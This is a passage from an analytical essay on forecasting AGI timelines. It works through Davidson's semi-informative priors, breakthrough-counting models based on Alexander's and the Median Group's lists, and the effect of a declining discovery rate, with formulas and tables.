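Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. One of the several ways he chooses f for this definition is to compare computation with research. Over seven years, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings, while total researcher-years in AI roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treats five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036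 if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

He also tries two benchmarks from biology. For the "lifetime anchor", he assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, roughly 10^24 operations. For the "evolutionary anchor", he assumes an even chance by 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. In this second case he starts counting trials at 10^21 operations, about two weeks of a brain's activity, on the grounds that nobody could develop and debug AGI with less.

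With $100 billion of spending, the evolutionary anchor gives a 22% chance by 2036 and the lifetime anchor 16%, even though evolution's total is 10^17 times larger. The evolutionary anchor gives the higher chance because it starts counting failures later. GPT-3, which Davidson took as the largest training run up to 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 operations. This is only 2.5 factors of ten past that starting point, so almost none of the 64 years count as failures under this anchor. Spending $100 billion at the lower prices he projected for 2036 would add 6.3 factors of ten, which gives a probability of 6.3/(20 + 2.5 + 6.3), or 22%.

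Davidson's last version spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 and puts the other 20% on higher amounts. He gives the four versions equal weight, averages over low and high spending, and gets 15%. The table shows his results for AGI by 2036 under all three definitions.

| Assumptions | Calendar years | Researcher-years | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
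| Low f, slow growth in effort | 1.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Central values | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| High f, fast growth in effort | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| High f, fast growth and a late start | 12% | 25% | 28% |

The 15% is not directly comparable with the 4% and 8% beside it, because half of its weight is on versions with a late start, while the other two central figures are based on every failure since 1956.

### Combining the rules

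Davidson gives each rule an initial weight rather than choosing one, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that a rule loses weight if it made AGI by 2020 likely. To show why the weights have to change, he uses the example of a button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one. Someone who thinks the two equally likely gives the first press a 25% chance of a sound. If the weights stay fixed, the second and third presses also get 25%, so the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 58%. This contradicts the person's belief that there is a 50% chance the button never makes a sound.

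In his central case, Davidson gives each of the three definitions of a trial an initial weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The table shows the update calculated from his inputs, with researcher-years growing 11% a year and the largest training run costing $1 billion by 2036. The computation row combines three of the versions above, with half of its weight on the evolutionary anchor.

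| Rule | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Updated weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Computation | 30% | 72% | 28% | 14% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average of the last column is 7.4%. Davidson reports 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. Updating the weights barely changes the average, which would have been 7.6% with the original weights. More than half of the total comes from the computation row, and most of that from the evolutionary anchor, so the result depends heavily on a hypothesis that Davidson calls highly speculative.

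Davidson's low estimate of 1% uses f = 1/1000, ignores computation and includes a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate of 18% uses f = 1/100, mostly late starts and $100 billion of spending. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. According to Epoch AI, the central forecast reaches 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100.

### Can a constant chance describe research?

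A field that builds on its own results doesn't have the same chance of success every year. No number of inventors in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb. By the time Thomas Edison's team was testing thousands of materials for the filament, each test perhaps had a similar small chance of working. A constant chance may therefore describe the last stage of a search reasonably well but the whole search badly. Davidson accepts that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. A forecaster can partly correct for this by choosing a later start time, although the chance would then jump from zero instead of rising gradually.

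Davidson's main reply, in Appendix 12 of the report, is that the forecast doesn't depend on the trials being real. The method produces a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will need, and a forecaster can accept this distribution without believing in the trials. The choice of distribution matters only if a reasonable alternative would give a very different forecast. Davidson argues that an alternative would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same views about how hard AGI looked in 1956, how much to learn from failure and how fast effort will grow. He finds a change this small for models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, if they assign the same chance to AGI in the first hundred years.

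He also considers a distribution that, as seen from 1956, gives every year the same probability instead of giving later years less. He reports that this raises the forecast from 4.2% to 5.3% when f is 1/300, and from 8.9% to 16% when f is 1/100. However, the 5.3% and 16% leave out the update on the failures up to 2020. With the update, they become 16/236, or 6.8%, and 16/36, or 44%. The first is still within a factor of two of Davidson's 4.2%, but the second is about five times his 8.9%. He could fairly answer that giving each year 1% amounts to certainty that AGI will arrive within a century of 1956, and that nobody in the isolation he imagines could be so sure. But the example shows that the shape of the distribution matters a great deal to anyone who has a reason to expect AGI by a certain date. Davidson says that his framework doesn't suit such a person, and he doesn't regard his argument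 in the appendix as conclusive.

### The choice of comparisons

Reviewers suggested comparing AGI with hard business problems and with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Someone who gave weight to the ancient ambitions would choose a much lower f. Davidson replies that AGI differs from them because a well-funded scientific field is trying to build it, most experts think it is possible in principle, and human beings are proof that general intelligence can exist. These are good reasons not to treat AGI like alchemy, but they don't determine whether f should be 1/100 or 1/900. That choice alone changes the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 1.6%.

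The comparisons are also too rough to distinguish AGI from something slightly easier or harder, which matters because forecasts vary so much with the definition. Davidson proposes a useful test, which he leaves to future work: collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, apply the method to each and check whether the forecasts were well calibrated.

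Academic reviewers also objected to the precision of the numbers and to the use of a single probability. Davidson agrees that only the first significant figure means anything. A single figure of 8% also doesn't show whether the rules behind it agree or whether some give 1% and others 18%. This makes no difference to someone who maximises expected value, but a more cautious decision-maker would want to know. The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by saying that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while in other papers readers have to dig for them. Readers have to dig for an assumption behind Davidson's 15% for computation, since his summary mentions the weight on late starts only in a footnote.

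### Evidence that the prior leaves out

The person in isolation knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson deliberately excludes this evidence, along with expert surveys and estimates of how much work remains, to give people a starting point they can adjust. Someone who gets 5% from the method can then raise or lower that figure based on the other evidence. He says that the more confidence people have in such evidence, the less they should rely on his number, and that the method is useless when the evidence is very good. For example, a prior for a phone's release date is unnecessary if the manufacturer has already announced the date.

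In 2021, the excluded evidence pointed both ways. Expert surveys and a draft report by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra on the computation that transformative AI might need gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than his. But AI systems were still far from matching people at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research, so Davidson thought his probabilities for the next few years were too high. In his simplest correction, someone who is sure in 2021 that AGI won't arrive before the end of 2025 counts those years as failures in advance. This lowers the central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The correction can only lower the forecast, so it can't represent the rapid progress that has since led many forecasters to expect AGI much sooner.

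## When several breakthroughs are still needed

Davidson's main calculation treats AGI as a single event. Many sceptics instead believe that AGI will arrive only after researchers find the last of several missing ideas. If researchers still need k breakthroughs, the forecast depends on both k and the discovery rate. A forecaster has to estimate both from a list of past breakthroughs and a guess about future ones.

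### The Median Group's list of insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, compiled a dated list of the main technical insights behind AI and used it to build an interactive forecast. The group uses "insight" to mean an advance in understanding that lets AI systems do more with the same resources, which excludes gains from buying more computing power. The list goes back to Han dynasty China, according to *More Insight Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

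Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts describes the Median Group's method. The group estimated the pace of discovery by fitting a straight line to the insights made since 1945 that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s neural network design for sequences such as text. The user then supplies a probability distribution over the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found, or accepts a long-tailed Pareto distribution. Extending the line until all the necessary insights have been found gives a probability distribution over completion dates.

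If insights arrive at a steady pace, the remaining wait depends almost entirely on the share of the necessary insights already found. If we ignore insights from before 1945 and suppose that the 81 years since then have produced 90% of what AGI needs, the rest would take another nine years. If the share is 50%, the wait is 81 years, and if it is 10%, the wait is 729 years. Nobody can measure this share, because the total includes insights that nobody has had yet.

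Epoch AI lists the model's results as a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Applying Lindy's law in 2018 to the 73 years since 1945 gives a median of 2091. The long tail of the Pareto distribution probably explains most of the difference, since it leaves a large chance that researchers have found only a small part of what they need. When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five quantitative models, they gave this one an average of 3%, compared with 28% for Davidson's. In its review, Epoch AI particularly doubts the straight line, because discovery could slow down as the easy insights run out or speed up as research grows.

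### Alexander's argument from common ancestors

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks how different AGI would have to be from today's language models, rather than estimating a share. He thinks of AI systems as an evolutionary tree, in which all chatbots have a recent common ancestor and share only a very distant one with everything else that descends from the multi-layer perceptron. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. On this view, people who think language models are a dead end usually want to go back only as far as the transformer, or at most to deep learning.

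Each branching point has a date, so Lindy's law gives a wait for an advance of similar size. Alexander gives a 25% chance that something as fundamental as the transformer will arrive within three years, and also applies the law to deep learning, which is sixteen years old. The median wait for an equally fundamental advance is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within a little over five. Alexander doesn't go back further, but the same rule gives a 25% chance that something as fundamental as the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 will arrive within about twenty years. Sceptics who think AGI needs an advance that fundamental have a much better case for long timelines.

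He also argues that a new paradigm would take effect quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but AI companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power to train a new kind of model at full size. He thinks the leading companies have little reason to gamble on anything else while language models keep improving with scale. His most ambitious claim is that if scaling stalls, they will try existing proposals, find one that works after a few months of confusion, and carry on from where they left off.

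If that is right, breakthroughs arrive when researchers need them, and the gaps between past ones are little help in predicting the next wait. His own landmarks are some evidence against this view, because none falls between 1967 and 2010, when researchers certainly wanted better methods. A defender could reply that those researchers lacked computing power more than ideas. Either way, a proposal that nobody has tested at scale is not yet a breakthrough, and a forecaster who expects the search to take months needs a reason to think that one of the existing proposals works.

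### The wait for the k-th breakthrough

Alexander's calculation covers one further breakthrough and uses a single gap. The time-invariant Laplace rule can use the whole list and extends to any number of breakthroughs.

If the rate λ is known, the number of breakthroughs in the next t years follows the Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly n is e^(−λt) (λt)^n / n!. For an unknown rate, the forecaster averages this over the posterior, a Gamma distribution with shape a and inverse scale T. Here T is the length of the record in years, and a is the number of recorded events plus the virtual success. The average is

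P(exactly n in t years) = C(a + n − 1, n) × (1 − x)^a × x^n, where x = t/(T + t),

and C(a + n − 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from a + n − 1. Adding up the terms from n = k onwards gives the chance that the k-th breakthrough arrives in time:

P(at least k in t years) = ∫₀^x u^(k−1) (1 − u)^(a−1) du / ∫₀^1 u^(k−1) (1 − u)^(a−1) du.

Mathematicians call this ratio the regularised incomplete beta function and write it I_x(k, a). When a is a whole number, the ratio equals the chance that a coin with probability x of heads lands heads k times before it lands tails a times. Heads become more likely as the forecast period gets longer and less likely as the record gets longer. When k is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 + t/T)^(−a), which is the time-invariant rule.

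Alexander's list has four landmarks since 2010. The window starts with the first, deep learning, so it doesn't count as evidence about the rate. The other three plus the virtual success make a = 4, and T is 16 years. For a ten-year forecast, x is 10/26, and the chance of no breakthrough is (16/26)^4, or 14%. The chance of exactly one is 4 × 10/26 × 14%, or 22%, and the chance of exactly two is 21%. Researchers therefore have an 86% chance of making at least one breakthrough in ten years, a 64% chance of at least two and a 42% chance of at least three.

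The median wait is 3.0 years for one breakthrough, 7.3 for two, 11.7 for three and 16 for four. If only one is missing, the most likely year for it is always the coming year. The most likely time for the last breakthrough is about three years from now if two are missing, and about six years from now if three are missing. People who expect the probability of AGI arriving to peak some years ahead are therefore right if AGI needs more than one breakthrough.

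A forecaster who treated the rate as known, at 4/16 or one breakthrough every four years, would get 92%, 71% and 46% for the same ten years. Uncertainty about the rate lowers all three figures, but it raises the chance of success when many breakthroughs are still needed. The chance of at least six in ten years is 8% if the rate is uncertain and 4% if it is known, because six would be unusual unless the true rate is higher than the record suggests.

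The choice of record matters more than this. If the forecaster uses all six of Alexander's landmarks and dates the earliest to 1950, then a is 6 and T is 76, and the chance of at least one more breakthrough within five years is 32%, compared with 66% using the landmarks since 2010. The table shows the chances over ten years, including those for a stricter count that keeps only deep learning and the transformer.

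| Breakthroughs needed | Four landmarks since 2010 | Only deep learning and the transformer | All six landmarks since 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 62% | 52% |
| 2 | 64% | 33% | 19% |
| 3 | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| 4 | 26% | 8% | 1% |

People who disagree moderately about one breakthrough disagree much more about several. The highest figure in the top row is less than twice the lowest, but in the row for three breakthroughs it is about seven times the lowest.

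All these figures depend on the assumption that any breakthrough brings AGI closer. If each new breakthrough has an even chance of being one that AGI needs, the needed ones arrive at half the rate, so ten years of research count as five. Based on the landmarks since 2010, the chance of making all the needed breakthroughs within ten years then falls to 66% if AGI needs one, 34% if it needs two and 15% if it needs three.

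### Davidson's separate requirements

The counting formula assumes that all breakthroughs come from a single stream, so fast progress in the past makes fast progress likely in the future. Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving includes a conjunctive model without this link, in which AGI has several requirements that researchers pursue at the same time. These could be capabilities, such as human-level vision, language and planning, or separate breakthroughs. Each requirement has its own unknown difficulty, and meeting one gives no evidence about how hard the others are. The chance of AGI within a given time is the product of the chances of meeting each requirement in that time.

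He wants to change the shape of the forecast without making AGI harder overall, so he raises the first-trial probability until AGI again has a 25% chance of arriving within a century of 1956. The probability rises from 1/300 to 1/100 for each of two requirements, or to 1/17 for each of ten.

With two requirements, the chance of meeting a particular one within n years of 1956 is n/(99 + n), and the chance of meeting both is the square of that. The chance of meeting both is 1 in 10,000 in the first year, compared with 1 in 300 in the original model, and 1.9% over the first sixteen years, compared with 5.1%. Early success is unlikely because researchers would have to meet both requirements in a short time. The yearly chance rises later, since they may already have met one requirement and need only the other. Davidson finds that his conjunctive models overtake the original after 25 to 50 years,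 and he considers this pattern more realistic.

Having several requirements therefore slightly raises his forecast for 2036, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two requirements and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast rises because he takes into account that AGI did not exist at the end of 2020, but not how many requirements were still missing. With two requirements, there is a 56% chance that only one was missing by then. If the forecaster knew that both were missing, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 0.8%.

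Davidson also tries a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps in order and can complete at most one a year. This has no simple formula, so he simulates it. The yearly chance of AGI stays low for longer, then rises further to compensate. With ten steps, it overtakes that of the original model after about fifty years, and from then on the two differ by at most a factor of about two. This agreement, too, depends on not knowing how many steps remain and on keeping the chance for the first century fixed.

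In an appendix, Davidson calculates the chance of AGI for someone who claims to know how many requirements remain. He gives each requirement Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2 and assumes that researchers have failed to meet any of the remaining ones in 64 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% with one requirement left, 4% with two, 0.8% with three and 0.03% with five. The chances by 2120 are less extreme, at 61%, 37%, 22% and 8% respectively.

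The counting formula gives the same figures for a field that has had no breakthroughs in 64 years. With a = 1, the chance of at least k events is x^k, where x is 16/80, or 20%. In a single stream, breakthroughs come one after another, which makes a set of them harder to complete than if researchers could pursue them all in parallel. But an early breakthrough suggests a high rate, which makes the next one more likely, and in this case the two effects cancel exactly.

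The models give different estimates once some breakthroughs have been made. Davidson points out that if AGI had a thousand requirements and researchers had met 997 of them, his model would still give 0.8% for the last three, because it treats the requirements as independent. He calls this assumption aggressive and fairly unrealistic. In the counting formula, each success raises the estimated rate for everything that follows. If three breakthroughs are still missing and Alexander's landmarks from the sixteen years since 2010 are a guide to the remaining problems, the chance of finding all three within ten years is 42%. If the three are separate problems that remain unsolved after sixteen years of work, and the landmarks are no guide to them, the chance is (10/26)^3, or 6%.

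Neither extreme is plausible, so a forecaster should choose a figure between 6% and 42%. The same people work on the remaining problems with many of the same tools, so past success is some evidence that they will solve these too. But a problem that is still unsolved after others were solved is probably harder than they were. The right figure depends on how similar the remaining problems are to the solved ones. Sceptics and optimists could usefully debate that similarity directly, because a longer list of missing capabilities does not settle it.

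### Who decides what is on the list

Alexander's list of landmarks omits the LSTM, which the Median Group uses as its threshold, and backpropagation, the method for training multi-layer networks that became popular in the 1980s. Both fall in the list's 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning. Adding them raises the chance of another breakthrough within five years from 32% to 40% when counting from 1950, but has no effect when counting from 2010.

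Alexander chose his landmarks as steps towards modern language models. That was enough for his argument, but it creates a problem for anyone who uses them to estimate a rate of breakthroughs, because the list includes only ideas that led to the systems that succeeded. In 1990 nobody could have said which line of research would matter, and if AGI turns out to need an idea from outside language modelling, a future historian will draw up a different list.

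Recent advances are also easier to remember. Four of Alexander's six landmarks fall in the last 16 years of a 76-year period. If the five after the first had fallen at random over the whole period, the chance of at least four coming so late would be less than 1%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the clustering was visible before anyone chose to test for it. Even so, the dates are hard to explain if the rate was constant and the list is unbiased.

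The rate may really have risen, since far more people now work on AI, or the list may be more detailed near the present. "Neural networks" covers a decade of early work in one entry, and "modern deep learning" combines better training methods with larger datasets and faster chips. Training on human feedback and chain-of-thought reasoning each have their own entry, although both are ways to get more out of an existing language model. A list written in 2060 might well count them as part of the transformer. Without these two entries, the chance of another breakthrough within five years falls from 66% to 42%, with the record still starting in 2010.

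The end of the record has the opposite bias. An idea's importance can take years to become clear, as the transformer's did before ChatGPT, so a list written today may leave out something from 2025 or 2026 that later turns out to be a landmark. We can't tell from the dates alone which bias is larger.

*More Insight Timelines* calls for lists that weight each insight by its importance. The weights would still be matters of judgement, but readers could raise or lower the threshold for inclusion and see how the rate changes. It would also help if several people compiled lists separately, using a threshold fixed in advance, because the spread between their rates would show how much the estimate depends on who compiled the list. Until then, forecasters can at least report results for a strict list and a generous one.

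### How many breakthroughs remain

Estimates of k are even less settled. In January 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs". He expected them to concern continual learning, memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. By April he was speaking of several major advances, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

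Hassabis named nearly the same problems both times, so he may not have changed his mind. The number of breakthroughs needed may also differ from the number of problems. One idea might give AI systems both continual learning and better memory, while another problem might need three ideas or just steady engineering. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's AlphaZero and related programs had already learned continually in games, but that nobody yet knows whether such methods will work in the messier real world. If they do, continual learning may need no new breakthrough.

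Sceptics give longer lists. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that, in early 2025, a panel of 24 experienced researchers pointed to long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Continual learning and planning appear on every one of these lists, which is decent evidence that researchers regard them as real obstacles, but much weaker evidence about how many breakthroughs are needed to overcome them.

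Whatever its value, k has to count advances of the same size as those used to estimate the rate. When Hassabis described the new ideas DeepMind is looking for, his example was the transformer, so the stricter count, which includes only deep learning and the transformer, best matches his "big breakthroughs". It gives a 29% chance of one more within three years and a 7% chance of two. Counting all four landmarks since 2010 raises those chances to 50% and 18%. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, though as recently as December 2025 he spoke of five to ten. He must therefore believe that discovery has become faster than this record suggests, that the missing ideas are already close, or that AGI may not need them. He is well placed to know, but an outsider using only the dates would be less confident.

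The same mismatch can make a person's forecasts look inconsistent over time. Someone might have said in 2010 that AGI was two breakthroughs away. If they count only the transformer as a breakthrough since then, they can fairly say that AGI is now one breakthrough away. But Alexander counts three breakthroughs over the same period, which would mean that AGI should already have arrived.

Since nobody knows k, a forecaster should assign probabilities to several values and average the resulting forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose someone gives equal weight to zero, one, two, four and six missing breakthroughs and estimates the rate of breakthroughs from the landmarks since 2010. The chance that researchers will have every idea they need is then 41% within five years and 57% within ten. The average number of missing breakthroughs is 2.6, and using only that average, rounded to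 three, would lower the chances to 15% and 42%.

This shortcut distorts the short-term forecast most, because that forecast depends heavily on the lowest values of k. Almost half of the 41% comes from the possibility that no breakthrough is missing, and nearly all the rest comes from the cases with one or two. Moving the sceptics' estimate from six to twelve would barely change the five-year figure, but ruling out zero and spreading its probability evenly over the other values would cut it to 27%. For forecasts of the next few years, the old dispute about whether existing methods are enough therefore matters more than how many missing breakthroughs anyone lists.

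## How a falling discovery rate changes the forecast

The forecasts for several missing breakthroughs assumed that the discovery rate is unknown but constant. If researchers make the easy discoveries first, later breakthroughs will be harder than the recorded ones, and a forecast based on the record will be too optimistic. The size of the error depends on how quickly the rate falls and, over long periods, on whether it falls towards zero.

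### Drawing from a finite pool

Suppose a field contains N discoveries, all equally hard, and researchers find each one at a rate of μ a year. After t years, each discovery has a chance of e^(−μt) of still being unknown, so on average N e^(−μt) remain. Researchers find each of these at rate μ, which makes the expected rate of new discoveries

Nμ e^(−μt).

The discovery rate decays exponentially, with a half-life of ln 2 / μ. If the pool holds 100 discoveries and μ is 0.05 per year, the rate starts at five a year and halves about every 14 years.

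Software engineers use the same formula for bugs. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a report for NASA, treats each bug as causing failures at its own rate until programmers notice and remove it. Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2017), in *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery*, count searches instead of years. Each search finds one item at random from a fixed set, and repeats add nothing. With 100 equally likely items, about 37 remain unfound after 100 searches and about 13 after 200.

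Real discoveries are not equally hard. To allow for this, Miller averages over bugs with different rates. If the values of μ follow a Gamma distribution with shape α and inverse scale β, the expected rate becomes

N(α/β) (1 + t/β)^(−(α+1)),

which falls as a power of time. The table compares two pools of 100 discoveries with the same average μ of 0.05. In the varied pool, α is 1 and β is 20 years.

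| Year | Discoveries per year, equal difficulty | Discoveries per year, varied difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

The discovery rate in the varied pool falls faster at first, because researchers soon use up the easy discoveries. It then falls more slowly, because the remaining discoveries are hard and take longer to make. After a century, about 17 discoveries remain in the varied pool and fewer than one in the other pool.

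A field may also have no practical limit on the number of discoveries. In a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems that range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems at each level. Solving all the problems at one level takes about ten times as much work as solving those at the level below. Every doubling of total effort therefore yields about the same number of discoveries, and the return on the next unit of effort is inversely proportional to all the effort so far.

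Cotton-Barratt checks how far this depends on researchers knowing which problems are easy. In one example, researchers work in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total effort rises from 200 units to 1,000, the return on further effort falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the logarithmic rule predicts a fifth. The rule is less accurate when few problems are left. It predicts that doubling effort to 2,000 units will halve the return, but the return falls only by a factor of 1.4 because work is now concentrated on the remaining problems.

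Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, reach a different power law for AI systems that generate candidate results, check them and retrain on those that pass. In their model, the chance of finding the j-th easiest result is proportional to 1/j^α, with α greater than 1, and the number of distinct discoveries grows as effort to the power 1/α. If α is 2, discoveries grow with the square root of effort, so twice as many take four times the effort. The power law holds only until the system has found a large share of a finite pool. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt cites, found the square-root pattern in young fields and a logarithmic one in mature fields. But the study counted first-rate contributors, and it is unclear how well their number measures progress.

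*Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (Arbesman, 2009) uses size to measure how easy discoveries are, since large asteroids, large mammals and light chemical elements are the easiest to find. It fits exponential curves to records going back two or three centuries. The average size of new asteroids and other minor planets fell by 2.5% a year, and that of new mammals by 2.6%, giving half-lives of 28 and 27 years. The half-life for elements was 93 years. The curve fitted the minor planets well but explained only about a third of the variation in the mammal and element records, so those two records can't distinguish an exponential decline from a power law. Size is also only an indirect measure of ease. Biologists kept describing about 250 new mammal species a decade as the animals got smaller, which Arbesman attributes to growing research effort.

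### The chance that the breakthrough never comes

For a single breakthrough, take a rate that starts at λ and falls exponentially, so that it is λe^(−δt) after t years. The chance of still waiting was e^(−λt) when the rate was constant. When it changes, λt is replaced by the rate added up over the whole wait:

P(still waiting after t years) = exp(−(λ/δ)(1 − e^(−δt))).

With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rate halves every 14 years. The chance of a breakthrough within ten years is 54.5%, compared with 63.2% at a constant rate, and the median wait rises from 6.9 to 8.5 years. The gap is wider after fifty years, when the chance is 84%, compared with 99%.

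As t grows, the chance that the breakthrough has not arrived approaches exp(−λ/δ) instead of zero. Here the breakthrough has a 13.5% chance (e^(−2)) of never arriving. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, that chance rises to 30%, and after twenty years it is 48%. If δ is above 0.144, which is a half-life below 4.8 years, the breakthrough will probably never arrive, so the wait has no median.

The ratio λ/δ is the average number of discoveries left in the pool, and the formula applies when the actual number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of two, there is a 13.5% chance that the pool is already empty. If researchers knew that exactly two equally hard discoveries remained, the rate would stay at 0.1 until they found one, and they would be certain to find one eventually. Miller shows that a forecaster who doesn't know the size of the pool or how hard the items are to find can't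 tell from a single record of discoveries whether the number was fixed or Poisson. The chance of "never" therefore depends on an assumption that the forecaster can't test with that record.

The forecast also depends on the rate in the distant future. If the rate falls towards 0.01 a year instead of zero, with the same starting value and the same δ for the part that decays, the ten-year chance rises only from 54.5% to 55.4%, but the chance of "never" falls from 13.5% to zero. Such a floor is plausible because new instruments and results open up new questions. Cotton-Barratt observes that the number of questions under study usually grows as a field develops. The ten-year figure is therefore much more reliable than the 13.5%, which is best read as the chance that the present line of research is exhausted without producing the breakthrough.

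If the discovery rate follows a power law, the breakthrough is certain to come eventually only if the rate falls as 1/t or more slowly in the long run, which makes its total over all future time infinite. If the rate falls faster than 1/t, the total is finite and there is some chance that the breakthrough never comes. Miller's finite pools have rates that fall faster than 1/t. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, if they continued forever at constant effort, would give a rate that falls exactly as 1/t.

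### Laplace's estimate and true decay

The time-invariant Laplace rule that Sevilla and Erdil derived is on the same boundary. After S events in T years and a further t years without one, the estimated rate is (S + 1)/(T + t). The integral of this rate over all future time is infinite, so the rule gives every event a 100% chance of happening eventually, whatever the values of S and T.

That certainty comes from the prior. In an essay on single problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt derives a similar result, in which the chance of success per extra unit of effort is a constant divided by the effort so far. He points out that this distribution implies that the problem can be solved, although some problems are impossible.

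For the first decade or so, Laplace's estimate and exponential decay can give almost the same forecast. Suppose researchers have made one breakthrough in a fixed window of twenty years. With the virtual success, the estimated rate is 2/20, or 0.1 a year, and without further breakthroughs it begins to fall by 5% a year. This matches the example with λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Years from now | Rate if still waiting, Laplace | Rate, exponential decay | Chance it has come, Laplace | Chance it has come, exponential decay |
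|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 36% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.061 | 56% | 54% |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 75% | 72% |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 92% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.0007 | 97% | 86% |
| Ever | | | 100% | 86% |

More generally, Laplace's estimate initially falls by a fraction 1/T each year, so a true decay with δ = 1/T will resemble it for a while. But if a breakthrough comes in year ten, Laplace's estimate goes back up to 3/30, or 0.1 a year, while someone who knows the decay curve keeps the rate at 0.061 because they learn nothing about it from the breakthrough.

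Forecasters would need many dated breakthroughs to detect decay in the discovery rate, and lists of AI breakthroughs have only a handful. If δ is 0.05, the rate falls by more than half over 16 years, but the first eight years should contain only 60% of the breakthroughs, compared with 50% at a constant rate. Forecasters comparing the two halves would need about 200 breakthroughs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

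The shape of a decline is even harder to establish. Miller finds no sharp boundary between finite and infinite pools of bugs in data from a limited period, and warns that a model with infinitely many bugs may fit data from a finite pool better than the correct model does. In *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, progress towards a fixed limit similarly looks much like logarithmic progress over a wide range of effort.

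### Combining decay with an unknown rate

A forecaster may believe that discoveries are getting harder and also be unsure how common they are. Suppose the present rate λ is unknown but the decay δ is given. The rate u years ago was then λe^(δu), and the rate s years from now will be λe^(−δs). The past and the future can therefore be measured in present-day years, meaning years at the present level of difficulty:

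T* = (e^(δT) − 1)/δ for the past T years, and

t* = (1 − e^(−δt))/δ for the next t years.

Each recorded breakthrough still contributes one factor of λ to the probability of the record, and the quiet periods between them now contribute e^(−λT*) in total. The rest of the derivation is the same as for a constant rate. If a is the number of counted events including the virtual success, the result is

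P(no breakthrough in the next t years) = (1 + t*/T*)^(−a).

For Alexander's landmarks since 2010, a is 4 and T is 16. With δ = 0.05, the 16 past years count as 24.5 years at today's discovery rate, because discoveries were easier then, and the next ten count as 7.9. These adjustments lower the chance of a breakthrough within ten years from 86% to 67%. Adjusting only the past years lowers it to 75%, which is more than half of the fall. A forecaster who takes today's rate to be the historical average and assumes it falls only from today onwards therefore makes less than half of the correction.

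All future time is equivalent to 1/δ, or twenty, years at the present rate, so the chance that no further breakthrough ever comes is (1 + 20/24.5)^(−4), or 9%. If we knew that the present rate was 4/24.5 per year, the chance would be 4%. Uncertainty about the rate raises the chance because the true rate may be much lower than the estimate.

The table shows how the forecast depends on δ. The column for three breakthroughs uses the counting formula from the previous section, with T* and t* in place of T and t.

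| Decay δ | Half-life of the rate | At least one breakthrough in ten years | At least three in ten years | Never another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 86% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.025 | 28 years | 77% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 67% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 45% | 4% | 41% |

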